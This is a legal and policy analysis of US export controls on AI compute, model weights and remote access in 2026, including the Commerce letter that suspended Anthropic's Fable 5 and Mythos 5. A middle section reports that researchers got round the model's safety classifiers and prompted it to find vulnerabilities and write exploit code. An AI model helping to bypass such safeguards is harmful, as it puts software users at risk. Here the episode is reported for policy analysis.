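**Linked data centers.** When several sites share computing resources and workloads as a single system, BIS counts their combined computing power toward the limit, even if only a digital network connects them. Suppose an operator rents 300 H100s to Chinese customers at each of three sites. Each site provides about 4.7 million TPP, but together they provide 14.2 million. If the sites are linked, new chips for any of them need a license. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves D:5 customers from the rest.

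A company that sells chips to a data center must now find out whom the data center serves and obtain enough information about how the operator checks those customers, including whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the operator cannot or will not provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

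The checks extend beyond the data center's direct customers. In the preamble, BIS also counts computing power rented to an acceptable customer that then trains models for a D:5 company or provides models to one. This indirectly brings hosted models back into the rules. If a Singaporean company rents chips in Malaysia, runs a model on them and sells access to Chinese firms, the Malaysian site may be providing computing power to China. It's hard to see how the operator should count chips that serve thousands of customers in turn, only some of them Chinese.

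The control also applies to chips that a data center already has. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as an in-country transfer, so an operator that later takes on enough Chinese customers needs a license even though the chips do not move. American operators are not exempt, according to WilmerHale. Sellers who ship without a license must tell the buyer about this license requirement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

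Data centers that already provided "significant" computing power to D:5 or Macau companies must get a license by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to continue. Operators that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions," which presumably means trouble buying more American chips. BIS will consider applications case by case and has not guaranteed a decision before the deadline. Comments on the rule are open until 19 January 2027.

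**Recommender systems.** WilmerHale explains that BIS waives the license requirement where D:5 customers use the chips solely for a "commercial recommender system," but the exporter must report the arrangement. Such a system ranks, filters or suggests products or content and cannot generate new content. A Chinese retailer could rent several thousand chips abroad to choose which products to show its customers. The operator has to make sure the retailer uses the chips for nothing else, which is difficult because they can also run a language model.

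The rule does not cover data centers in the United States because, according to National Law Review, § 744.24 restricts only exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. As the rule is written, a Chinese company could rent 10,000 chips in Ohio but would reach the licensing limit with 758 in Johor. American authorities can inspect the Ohio site and subpoena its operator, but the customer could still train a model there and download the weights to China, and BIS no longer controls that download as such.

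### Whether BIS could do this without a new law

BIS issued the rule despite its earlier advice on rented computing power and without waiting for the Remote Access Security Act. WilmerHale says it is unclear whether the existing statute supports every part of the rule.

BIS can argue that it is regulating chips, not a service. Chips remain subject to the EAR after they leave the United States, and export rules have long depended on what a buyer will do with an item. Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty On German Company* notes that a new use is enough for an in-country transfer, even if the item does not move. A chip that switches from serving Malaysian banks to serving a Chinese AI company arguably has a new end use.

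The first argument against BIS is that a new cloud customer doesn't change who uses the chip or for what purpose. A customer who rents computing time never holds the chip, and the operator uses it to sell computing power both before and after the customer arrives. If every new customer counted as a new end use, most of the world's cloud business would consist of in-country transfers, which nobody, including BIS, had previously supposed. Members of Congress had also assumed that the law did not reach this far. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced the Act, told colleagues that the existing physical controls do not apply to remote access, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

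BIS has its strongest argument when a company sells new chips to a data center knowing that the site will serve Chinese customers, because that case closely resembles older end-use controls, such as the one on goods for Chinese supercomputers. Its argument is weaker when it applies the control to a Malaysian operator that has owned its chips for years. The 90-day deadline is the part most open to challenge because, as WilmerHale observes, BIS did not identify which prohibition the license would protect an operator from violating. A court may not settle these questions soon. ECRA blocks the usual route for challenging a federal agency, and an operator that depends on American chips has good reason not to sue the agency that licenses them.

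Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule considerably narrows the earlier advisory opinions but does not overturn them.

### Arrangements that BIS considers already unlawful

BIS also claimed that some remote access had been illegal for years. In October 2023 it had required a license to send advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, under what is now § 744.23(a)(3). In the preamble to the November 2026 rule, it wrote that this phrase had always covered two arrangements in third countries:

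- The D:5 company bought the chips, directly or indirectly.
- The D:5 company was the only or main remote user, with more than 50 percent of the data center's total computing power.

BIS advised companies that had violated this requirement to disclose it voluntarily.

The old and new tests can lead to opposite results. If a data center in Malaysia has 1,000 H100s and rents 600 of them to one Chinese company, that company has access to about 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new limit. But it is using 60 percent of the site, so on BIS's reading the original shipment needed a license. If another operator has 100,000 H100s and rents 2,000 to Chinese companies, those customers use only 2 percent of the site, so the old control does not apply. The new one does, because they have access to nearly 32 million TPP.

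The claim about purchasers is fairly natural. If a Chinese company paid for the chips and had them installed in Johor, the exporter sent them there for that company in any ordinary sense. The claim about remote users is much harder to defend. The 2023 rule did not mention remote use or a 50 percent test, and National Law Review ridicules the idea that the prohibition existed all along. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier deployments contestable. Those statements also fit poorly with the May 2025 policy statement, which treated training for Chinese companies in foreign data centers as a red flag for weapons and military-intelligence uses. That warning would have been oddly limited if serving a Chinese company as the main customer was already illegal by itself.

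This leaves chip sellers and operators with an awkward decision about whether to disclose shipments made since the 2023 rule, which are still within the five-year limit for civil penalties. Disclosure would reduce a fine, but it may mean admitting to conduct that a court would not consider a violation. A criminal case would be much weaker, because BIS's published advice suggested that the conduct was lawful.

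### Moving closed weights abroad today

A developer copying closed weights to another country in December 2026 no longer has to count training operations, estimate the floor set by published models or find a license exception. The recipient's parent company no longer has to be from a listed country, and the site no longer needs guards at every entrance or a FedRAMP assessor. The US trade controls that cover all kinds of goods still apply.

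An American developer's weights are generally still subject to the EAR unless the developer publishes them. Without ECCN 4E091, most general-purpose models probably fall into EAR99, the category for items that are subject to the regulations but are not on the control list. EAR99 items can go to most customers in most countries without a license.

| What to check | When the transfer needs permission |
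|---|---|
| Letters from the government | BIS has told the company that its models need a license, as the government did with one developer in June 2026 |
| Classification | The model fits another entry on the control list, for example because the developer built it to help produce a controlled item |
| Recipient | The recipient is on the Entity List with a license requirement for all items, or BIS has denied its export privileges |
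| End use | The sender knows that the recipient will use the model for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles, or military intelligence in certain countries |
| Country | The weights are going to Cuba, Iran, North Korea or a Russian-occupied region of Ukraine |
| Treasury sanctions | The recipient is on a sanctions list, or a sanctioned party owns at least half of it |
| Chips at the site | The server needs new controlled chips, or the site provides too much computing power to D:5 companies |

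Recipient checks also apply to updates sent after the first transfer. In October 2026 Lambda Research, an American maker of optical design software, paid $2 million to settle 66 alleged violations, according to Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026). Its software was EAR99 or believed to be, and some of it had gone to Huawei's Japanese subsidiary through a distributor. BIS objected to the automatic updates and maintenance as well as the original sales. It also treated USB devices that unlocked the software as a release of the software. A developer that licenses weights to a foreign bank would have to screen the bank each time it sends a new version.

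Transfers within a foreign country carry a similar risk. In January 2026 BIS fined Exyte, a German engineering company, $1.5 million because its Chinese affiliate had arranged for a local distributor to deliver 884 ordinary items, such as flowmeters, to a chipmaker on the Entity List. The goods stayed in China during those transfers, and Exyte had reported the matter itself. A developer could face the same charge if it arranged for its reseller in Singapore to pass a copy of a model to a listed company's office there.

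In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties. It suspended that rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Unless BIS has extended the suspension, the rule is in force again, and exporters need to check a customer's ownership as well as its name.

Treasury sanctions generally bar services as well as goods, so a developer can violate them by letting an Iranian ministry query a model through an API, even though BIS would not consider this an export of the model.

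The current rules apply as follows to the five cases from the discussion of who could hold weights, assuming no letter, listed party or prohibited use is involved.

| Case | Under the framework | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An American cloud company stores an American developer's weights in France | Allowed under AIA if the site met the security standard | No license for the weights |
| The same company stores them in Malaysia | Allowed under AIA if the site met the security standard | No license for the weights; separate conditions on the chips |
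| An Emirati operator wants the weights at its own data center | License needed, presumption of denial | No license for the weights; the chips may need one |
| A French developer sends weights trained in France to a Brazilian company | American license needed, presumption of denial | No American license, because the training chips no longer bring the weights under the EAR |
| A foreign engineer on the permanent staff of an American laboratory opens the weights | Exempt | Generally no license |

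China is in Country Group D:5, which matters a great deal for chips but does not create a general license requirement for EAR99 items. If an American developer sold a copy of its best closed model for civilian use to a private Chinese company that was not on any restricted-party list, the general rules would probably not require a license. Some rules might not apply even to a buyer with ties to the Chinese military, since the broad rule on military end users in China covers only certain entries on the control list. The narrower rule on military intelligence does cover EAR99 items, but it normally depends on what the seller knows about the buyer.

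Such a sale is unlikely because, for commercial reasons, the leading developers of closed models rarely give their weights to any customer. A developer under financial pressure, or one bought by a foreign investor, might be more willing to sell. BIS could still stop the sale by sending the developer an is-informed letter, if it learned of the plan before the developer transferred the weights.

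## Restricting a single developer's models by letter

In June 2026, the US government sent Anthropic an is-informed letter restricting Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The restriction lasted 18 days, and for most of that time no customer anywhere could use either model. As its legal basis, the government claimed for the first time that a company exports an AI model when it lets a foreigner use it.

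### From release to restoration

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check its requests and answers, and block those that look like help with hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive cybersecurity. It had released an earlier Mythos model the same way in April, warning that the model's skill at finding software flaws made a wide release too risky (Fortune, 2026).

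Soon after Fable 5's release on 9 June, the government learned that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way around the model's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that former White House AI adviser David Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" for the export controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

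According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The company reported that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and Commerce did not publish an assessment to compare them with.

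Anthropic received the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Lutnick required a license for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reproduces the wording from Bloomberg. He also threatened prompt criminal and civil penalties.

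Anthropic described the order as covering every "foreign national," which is slightly too broad. The EAR's term, "foreign person," excludes permanent residents of the United States but includes companies incorporated abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check any user's status in real time under either definition, so it disabled both models for all customers that evening. Its other models stayed available.

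More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government on 14 June to lift the restriction. Four days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Commerce for its legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria for restoring access (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic's technical staff met with officials almost daily.

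Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a license to organizations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter's terms, under which Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed under the original license requirement.

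On 30 June Commerce lifted the requirement for both models. In return, according to 9to5Mac, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on procedures for future releases. It had also trained a new classifier, which it said blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99 percent of cases. Fable 5 passes a blocked request to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tells the user. The new classifier also stops ordinary programming work more often.

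| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Organizations on the government's list |
| 1 July | The general public again | A set of US organizations, with wider access under discussion |

### The two provisions Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on one provision of the export control statute, ECRA, and one of the regulations. The statutory provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), directs Commerce to control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, and it allows interim controls while a permanent rule is pending. These controls can include informing a person that a license is required, so Congress expected Commerce to use letters. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign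 military intelligence* (2026) cites an export control expert who said Commerce had never used this power before.

The difficulty is that the power applies to technologies the government has already identified under the preceding subsection, which calls for a process involving several agencies and a period for public comment. Nothing about the Anthropic case appeared in the Federal Register, where the government would normally have asked for comments. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the restriction had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. He was describing the well-established practice for is-informed letters under the regulations, which BIS can send without approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That practice does not show that Commerce could skip a step in the statute.

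Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a license when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It covers all items subject to the EAR, including those not on the control list. Commerce therefore did not need a classification number for the models, but it did need to show that they were items subject to the EAR and that the transactions it restricted were exports.

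### What was new about it

Letters of this kind are usually much narrower. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Just Security, 2026) explains that Commerce has fairly regularly used them to require licenses for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. In April 2025, for example, BIS told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell its H20 chip to China. The letter led Nvidia to take a $5.5 billion charge, but it was easy to follow because Nvidia knew which chips it was shipping to which country.

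According to Mondaq, Commerce had never treated an AI model as controlled technology, as distinct from its weights or source code. The diffusion framework had covered only weights. The distinction matters because a customer who uses a model through an API receives neither its weights nor its source code. The EAR defines technology as information for developing, producing or using an item, and Lutnick did not identify any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 supplied such information.

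Commerce could have argued that the models' answers are technology, since an answer might contain what someone needs to build a controlled hacking tool. Rozenshtein considers this arguable. But Lutnick restricted the models, not particular kinds of answers, and most of what a public chatbot writes is unrelated to any controlled item.

**Access as an export.** Inside the United States, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that customers who send a prompt and read the reply receive no such release, because they never see the weights, architecture or code. It cites BIS's 2016 statement that merely having potential access to technology does not reveal it. BIS's three advisory opinions on cloud computing support the same conclusion for customers abroad.

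Commerce's best reply is probably that access makes distillation possible. The essay answers by comparing this to object code. An engineer can, with effort, reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. This is a good argument for foreign users in California, but it doesn't help users in Canada. Sending object code to another country is an ordinary export, so their case depends on the cloud opinions.

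The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have claimed the exemption for published software. That argument is weaker for a model that nobody could download, but Commerce's own theory would have strengthened it. If answering a customer's question releases the model to that customer, then offering Fable 5 to anyone who signs up looks rather like publishing it. This reasoning would not apply to Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

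Commerce had a stronger legal basis for requiring licenses for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because opening a weights file is very likely a release. But this requirement had little to do with the reported danger, since the Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards by prompting the model, not by accessing its weights. Rozenshtein notes that the order could also have shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

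Section 744.22 covers particular countries, but the June letter applied worldwide, treating a bank in Toronto the same as a ministry in Beijing. Mondaq finds that the models' reported offensive abilities give Commerce a factual basis for its worry about foreign military intelligence, but it finds no precedent for basing a worldwide requirement on that concern.

The government could defend the scope as a precaution, since Chinese distillers had already got around Anthropic's own ban on customers in China and a restriction limited to China and Russia would have added little. That argument is persuasive for anonymous accounts opened abroad, but much less so for the company's own staff, or for allied governments and banks whose identity Anthropic could check.

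### Other legal routes

Both Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay treat ECCN 4E091 as already rescinded in June 2026, but BIS had only stopped enforcing it. Commerce could have announced that it would enforce the entry against the most capable models. However, the entry did not cover API access, so enforcing it would not have stopped any customer from using Fable 5. It also exempted the permanent employees of American laboratories. Controlling who possesses the weights cannot fix a flaw that people exploit through prompts.

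Section 744.6 of the EAR would have suited a hosted model better. It restricts the support Americans may give certain foreign users, including military-intelligence agencies, and performing a service can count as support even when nothing is exported. BIS can notify a company about particular activities under that section too. However, it would have supported a ban only on serving those agencies and perhaps their intermediaries, not on serving all foreigners.

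The Treasury Department can use its sanctions powers to restrict cloud services, and already does so against Russia. According to the Harvard essay, those powers probably would not have worked here. The statute behind them, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), bars the government from restricting "informational materials," which arguably include a model's written answers. The Treasury also has no close equivalent of an is-informed letter.

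### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic objected to the order but did not challenge it in court. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. The company argued that if every narrow bypass justified a recall, developers could release hardly any new models. By the time a customer sued eleven days later, Anthropic was publicly thanking the administration for its efforts to settle the matter.

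The customer was Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for trial lawyers and employs developers in Canada. Its complaint, filed on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington, named Lutnick among the defendants. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" and argued that a company that loses the best available model for even a few weeks cannot catch up, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

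Legion asked the court to vacate the order. It made three main legal arguments:

- Commerce had exceeded its authority under ECRA and IEEPA, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported.
- No existing export classification covered access to a model that runs in the cloud, an argument that TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* describes.
- The model's outputs were informational materials, which IEEPA protects.

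The last argument could have failed because Lutnick had relied on a different statute. The first two were central to the case, and every AI company would have learned from a ruling on them whether its API was subject to export law.

The court never ruled because Legion dropped the suit after the government lifted the restriction, as Legion's own lawyers report in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A voluntary dismissal of this kind normally leaves the legal questions open, so the case neither supports nor limits the government's theory.

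The suit also shows why a customer is badly placed to bring the challenge. Commerce's order was addressed to Anthropic, not Legion. The government could have answered that Anthropic chose to disable the models for everyone, and Legion evidently expected this, since its complaint argued that Anthropic had acted only under threat of enforcement. Anthropic had the clearest right to sue, but it was negotiating with the department that would decide when it could sell its product again. It was also fighting the government in a separate case over the Pentagon's labeling it a supply-chain risk. A letter that lasts 18 days is likely to end before a court can decide whether it was lawful.

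### Reactions abroad

Foreign customers lost access overnight and without warning, including some who had built their work around the model. At the G7 summit that month, President Emmanuel Macron raised the matter at a lunch with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. He warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, it would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that build on their products, according to National Law Review.

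CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote that the suspension angered Europeans and hurt the cybersecurity defenders who had been using the models. Christakis (2026), a law professor at Grenoble, argued in *The Anthropic episode* that the suspension might reflect a legitimate security concern or a disproportionate response, but was not a deliberate "kill switch" against allies. The order's scope supports him, because it also excluded Anthropic's own foreign engineers in San Francisco and so was plainly not aimed at any one region. But for a French company planning its software, the motive matters less than the possibility of another suspension.

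In India, the response centered on building domestic models. Kohli (2026) argued for this in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, within two days of the shutdown. Business Today's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 ban sparks lawsuit against US Commerce Department* links to a report that the Indian government later backed 12 AI projects. Governments rarely choose such projects in a few weeks, so the suspension may have affected the timing more than the decision.

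Even with domestic models, most countries would still depend on the United States or China. According to the National Law Review article, the two countries hold roughly 90 percent of frontier computing power, and several national projects build on American or Chinese models. The Emirati model K2 Think, for example, started from Alibaba's Qwen. The most practical alternative to a closed American model is often an open Chinese one, which a company can download and keep. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in mid-June, while Fable 5 was unavailable.

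CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* treats this as a familiar risk of controlling too much. Buyers who lose access to an American product turn to inferior substitutes, and other countries invest in improving them. The effect of the 18-day suspension is hard to measure because Chinese models had a large share of usage on some platforms before June, and nobody has published figures showing that customers left American developers because of it.

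### Weighing the letter as a tool

Speed is the strongest argument for the letter. The diffusion framework gave companies four months between publication and the first compliance date, while Anthropic switched off both models within hours. If the Amazon researchers had found a way to get a model to run serious cyberattacks, a rule with a comment period would have come too late. The letter also led to the new classifier and Anthropic's commitments to the government.

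How well the order was targeted depends on disputed facts. Lutnick restricted one company's models, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict others with comparable hacking capabilities. If Anthropic is right that widely available models could do everything in the Amazon report, the order removed almost no risk. If the bypass could have unlocked the capabilities that led Anthropic to limit Mythos 5, it made sense to act against that one model first. Anthropic says that the technique exposed none of those capabilities, and that CAISI, Commerce's testing center, found Anthropic's old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Kessler told Congress that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, but without the assessment in this case, outsiders have only one side's evidence.

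The government's silence also made it harder to dismiss speculation, noted by Just Security, that it had singled out Anthropic. Relations between the two had broken down earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. However, a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release only days earlier, which would be odd if it were planning to act against the product.

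The letter was confidential, so other developers could not tell what would trigger a similar order. They first saw its text when Bloomberg published it on 16 June, and it contained no technical standard. Members of Congress from both parties complained about this. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process in the President's executive order of 2 June, under which developers voluntarily share new models with the government before release.

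These letters may mainly affect companies that never receive one. On the day of the second letter, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). No published order required this. A voluntary process works better for the government when a company that refuses may face a license requirement the same evening, but companies then have to follow unwritten terms.

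The restriction by nationality worked worst, because a developer may know a customer's email address, payment card and internet connection, but none of these shows citizenship. A filter based on location would wrongly admit a French student in Ohio and block an American in Paris. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider internal checks on users' nationality. Business customers would have to run those checks on their own staff, which carries legal risk because American law restricts discrimination by citizenship at work. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a Justice Department claim that its export compliance checks had discriminated in this way.

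Lutnick's second letter largely abandoned the nationality test. Approved organizations could let their foreign employees use Mythos 5, so access depended on the employer, much as it had under the diffusion framework's exemption for permanent staff. This worked because Mythos 5 had few customers and Anthropic knew who they were. There was no comparable list for the general public, which may explain why Fable 5 came back only when the government dropped the requirement altogether.

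### The position in December 2026

The 30 June letter appears to be the last public step concerning the two models, so neither needs a license under the June orders. But in late July, Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions because of Anthropic's own release policy and its understanding with officials. The company was coordinating with the government on wider access.

The BIS rule of November 2026 regulates computing power and removed the only control on weights, but it did not settle whether access to a model is an export. Commerce has not withdrawn the legal theory behind the June letters, and Congress has not confirmed it. Because the letters are confidential, BIS could have sent one to another developer without the public knowing.

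A new letter on the same terms would particularly affect a developer that keeps a copy of its weights in a foreign data center. The copy could stay where it was, but the developer would need a license to move it to another country or, on Commerce's reading, to let any foreign customer query it. The developer would also need a license if the site's administrators were local citizens who could open the file.

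## Setting security terms in overseas data center deals

Companies can now export model weights from the United States without a license, but many large projects abroad still need U.S. government approval for the chips that would run the models. The security terms for hosting a model abroad therefore depend on chip licenses, agreements between governments and contracts between companies. The diffusion framework would have set many of those terms in advance, including the number of chips.

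### What the quotas would have allowed

The framework capped chip exports to each country outside the listed partners and the embargoed group at 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. The cap doubled for a country whose government gave security assurances. A company with national validated status had a separate cap for each country where it built data centers, rising to 5.064 billion TPP by the end of 2027.

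The table converts these figures into H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, and into the newer chips in Nvidia's GB200 racks, at roughly 40,000.

| Allowance | Million TPP | H100s | GB200-generation chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer's small orders, per year | 26.9 | 1,700 | 670 |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 | 49,900 | 19,750 |
| One country with government assurances | 1,580 | 99,800 | 39,500 |
| One national validated company in one country, by the end of 2027 | 5,064 | 319,900 | 126,600 |

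Small orders did not count toward the country's total, as Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* notes, so the quota would rarely have affected universities and ordinary companies, but it mattered to anyone planning a large data center. A GB200-generation chip needs about 2 kilowatts including cooling, so an ordinary country's entire three-year allocation would have filled a site of about 40 megawatts. A national validated company could have built a site of about 250 megawatts.

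An American cloud company with universal status faced the 7 percent limit per country instead of a fixed cap. To install 100,000 of the newer chips in Abu Dhabi, it would have needed the equivalent of about 3.6 million H100s worldwide, a scale only the largest companies could have planned for.

Chip makers and cloud companies objected mainly to these limits. Nvidia called the framework misguided. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, wrote that it would shrink the global chip market for American companies by 80 percent and give the difference to China. In February 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration to drop the quantity caps but keep the security standards for data centers, which suggests that the largest operators did not consider those standards the main obstacle.

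Countries left off the list objected to their rank as much as to their chip quotas. Poland's government protested at being placed below Germany. The European Commission argued that the United States had a security interest in selling chips to the whole European Union without limits. The framework also conflicted with the EU's single market, because a company in Germany would have needed American permission to send a large batch of chips to Poland. The quota took no account of a country's size, so India and Luxembourg received the same allocation.

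The Biden administration defended the quotas as a way to keep frontier training in the United States and allied countries. Security conditions alone would not have achieved this, because much of the world's computing power could still have moved to well-guarded data centers in the Gulf. The quotas and the security conditions thus served different purposes, and a government could drop the quotas without dropping the security conditions.

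### The Gulf agreements

Two days after BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework, President Trump announced plans in Abu Dhabi for an AI campus with 5 gigawatts of capacity. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would operate data centers there and sell cloud services to the region. In return, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed to invest in American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own and to bring its national security rules closer to those of the United States.

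The first project on the campus is Stargate UAE, which G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank announced on 22 May 2025. G42 was to build a 1-gigawatt site, and OpenAI and Oracle were to operate it, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. Reuters reported in May that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies.

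Saudi Arabia's main buyer is Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Nvidia announced in May 2025 that Humain would start with 18,000 GB300 chips and might buy several hundred thousand over five years. In November 2025, Humain and Elon Musk's xAI announced plans for a 500-megawatt data center in the kingdom.

The licenses came more slowly and covered far fewer chips:

- **Microsoft** disclosed in November 2025 that it had licenses to send the UAE the equivalent of 60,400 older A100 chips, on top of 21,500 already there. Together these come to about 26,000 H100s.
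- **G42 and Humain** each received permission the same month to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Counted conservatively, at the GB200's 40,000 TPP, that is about 88,000 H100s for each company.

The framework could have allowed these first licenses, but not the reported plan for the UAE. A national validated company could have held the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2025 if it had first passed the ownership test and committed to the security standard. Under the UAE plan, G42's share of 100,000 chips a year would have exceeded the 2027 cap within two years. The American companies' 400,000 chips a year would have required them together to hold the equivalent of more than 14 million H100s worldwide.

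The published terms are much more specific about money than about security. According to Tom's Hardware, the licenses for Nvidia and Cerebras, another American chip maker, to supply the UAE required a dollar of Emirati investment in American AI infrastructure for every dollar spent at home. Commerce made the November licenses to G42 and Humain conditional on strict security and reporting requirements, but described them in general terms. ECRA makes license applications and the information in them confidential by default, so outsiders cannot compare the conditions with the guards, logs and yearly assessments that BIS prescribed in the framework.

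The same confidentiality makes it hard to tell whether either government has agreed to let frontier weights be stored in the Gulf. BIS's most detailed published text on the UAE is a July 2026 rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). It covers chips, servers, related software and technology, and some military and industrial goods. It does not authorize storing frontier weights or set any protections for them.

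Microsoft had raised the problem in May 2024, a month after it invested $1.5 billion in G42. Smith told Reuters that developers could not yet encrypt weights while a model was running. He said Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault," a physically separate area with restricted access for the chips and weights. The company had not published a commitment to build one.

### The draft of March 2026

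In March 2026 Commerce confirmed that officials were discussing how to turn the approach of the Middle East agreements into a general rule. The draft that Tom's Hardware described had three levels, measured in GB300 chips:

| Size of purchase | What the buyer would have needed |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | A faster license review |
| Medium-sized projects | Commerce's approval before applying for a license, disclosure of business activities, and possibly inspections by American officials |
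| 200,000 or more, for one operator in one country | Investment in American AI infrastructure, and security assurances between the two governments |

Commerce denied that it was returning to the diffusion framework, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous." The draft was in some ways broader than the framework, because anyone buying more than 1,000 chips would have needed prior approval, including buyers in the 18 countries that the framework had largely exempted. But the draft set no maximum, and its top level began at the equivalent of at least 500,000 H100s, well above what the framework would have allowed any national operator.

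Matching investment on the Emirati terms would require a buyer of American hardware to raise twice the capital. A Gulf sovereign wealth fund can do that, but a telecom company in Kenya or Vietnam probably can't. Tom's Hardware argues that the requirement would double the price of the hardware, which overstates the cost because the buyer would own a share of a data center in the United States and could earn a return on it. Matching investment keeps more computing power in the United States, which the framework tried to achieve with quotas, but it adds no security to the site abroad.

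BIS did not turn the draft into a rule. In November 2026 it issued a different set of controls instead.

### The list for the UAE

Four months before it issued those controls, BIS wrote new rules for a single country. Since October 2023 the UAE had needed licenses for advanced chips because it belonged to a country group that BIS watches for missile proliferation. Effective 10 July 2026, BIS moved it to Group A:5, which consists mostly of close allies. That would normally have ended the license requirement for chips, but BIS kept it for the UAE and exempted recipients that it named:

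| Recipient | Chips without a license? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | State-owned companies, contractors and grantees are not covered |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | No expiry date |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | No | BIS intends to review its license applications favorably |
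| Anyone else, including companies from allied countries | No | They may apply to join the list |

The exemption applies only if the company receiving the chips and every end user in the UAE are on the list. Purchasers and intermediaries do not have to be listed, according to Akin's *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A*. A French cloud company in Dubai therefore needs a license or approval for chips that the Emirati armed forces can receive without one.

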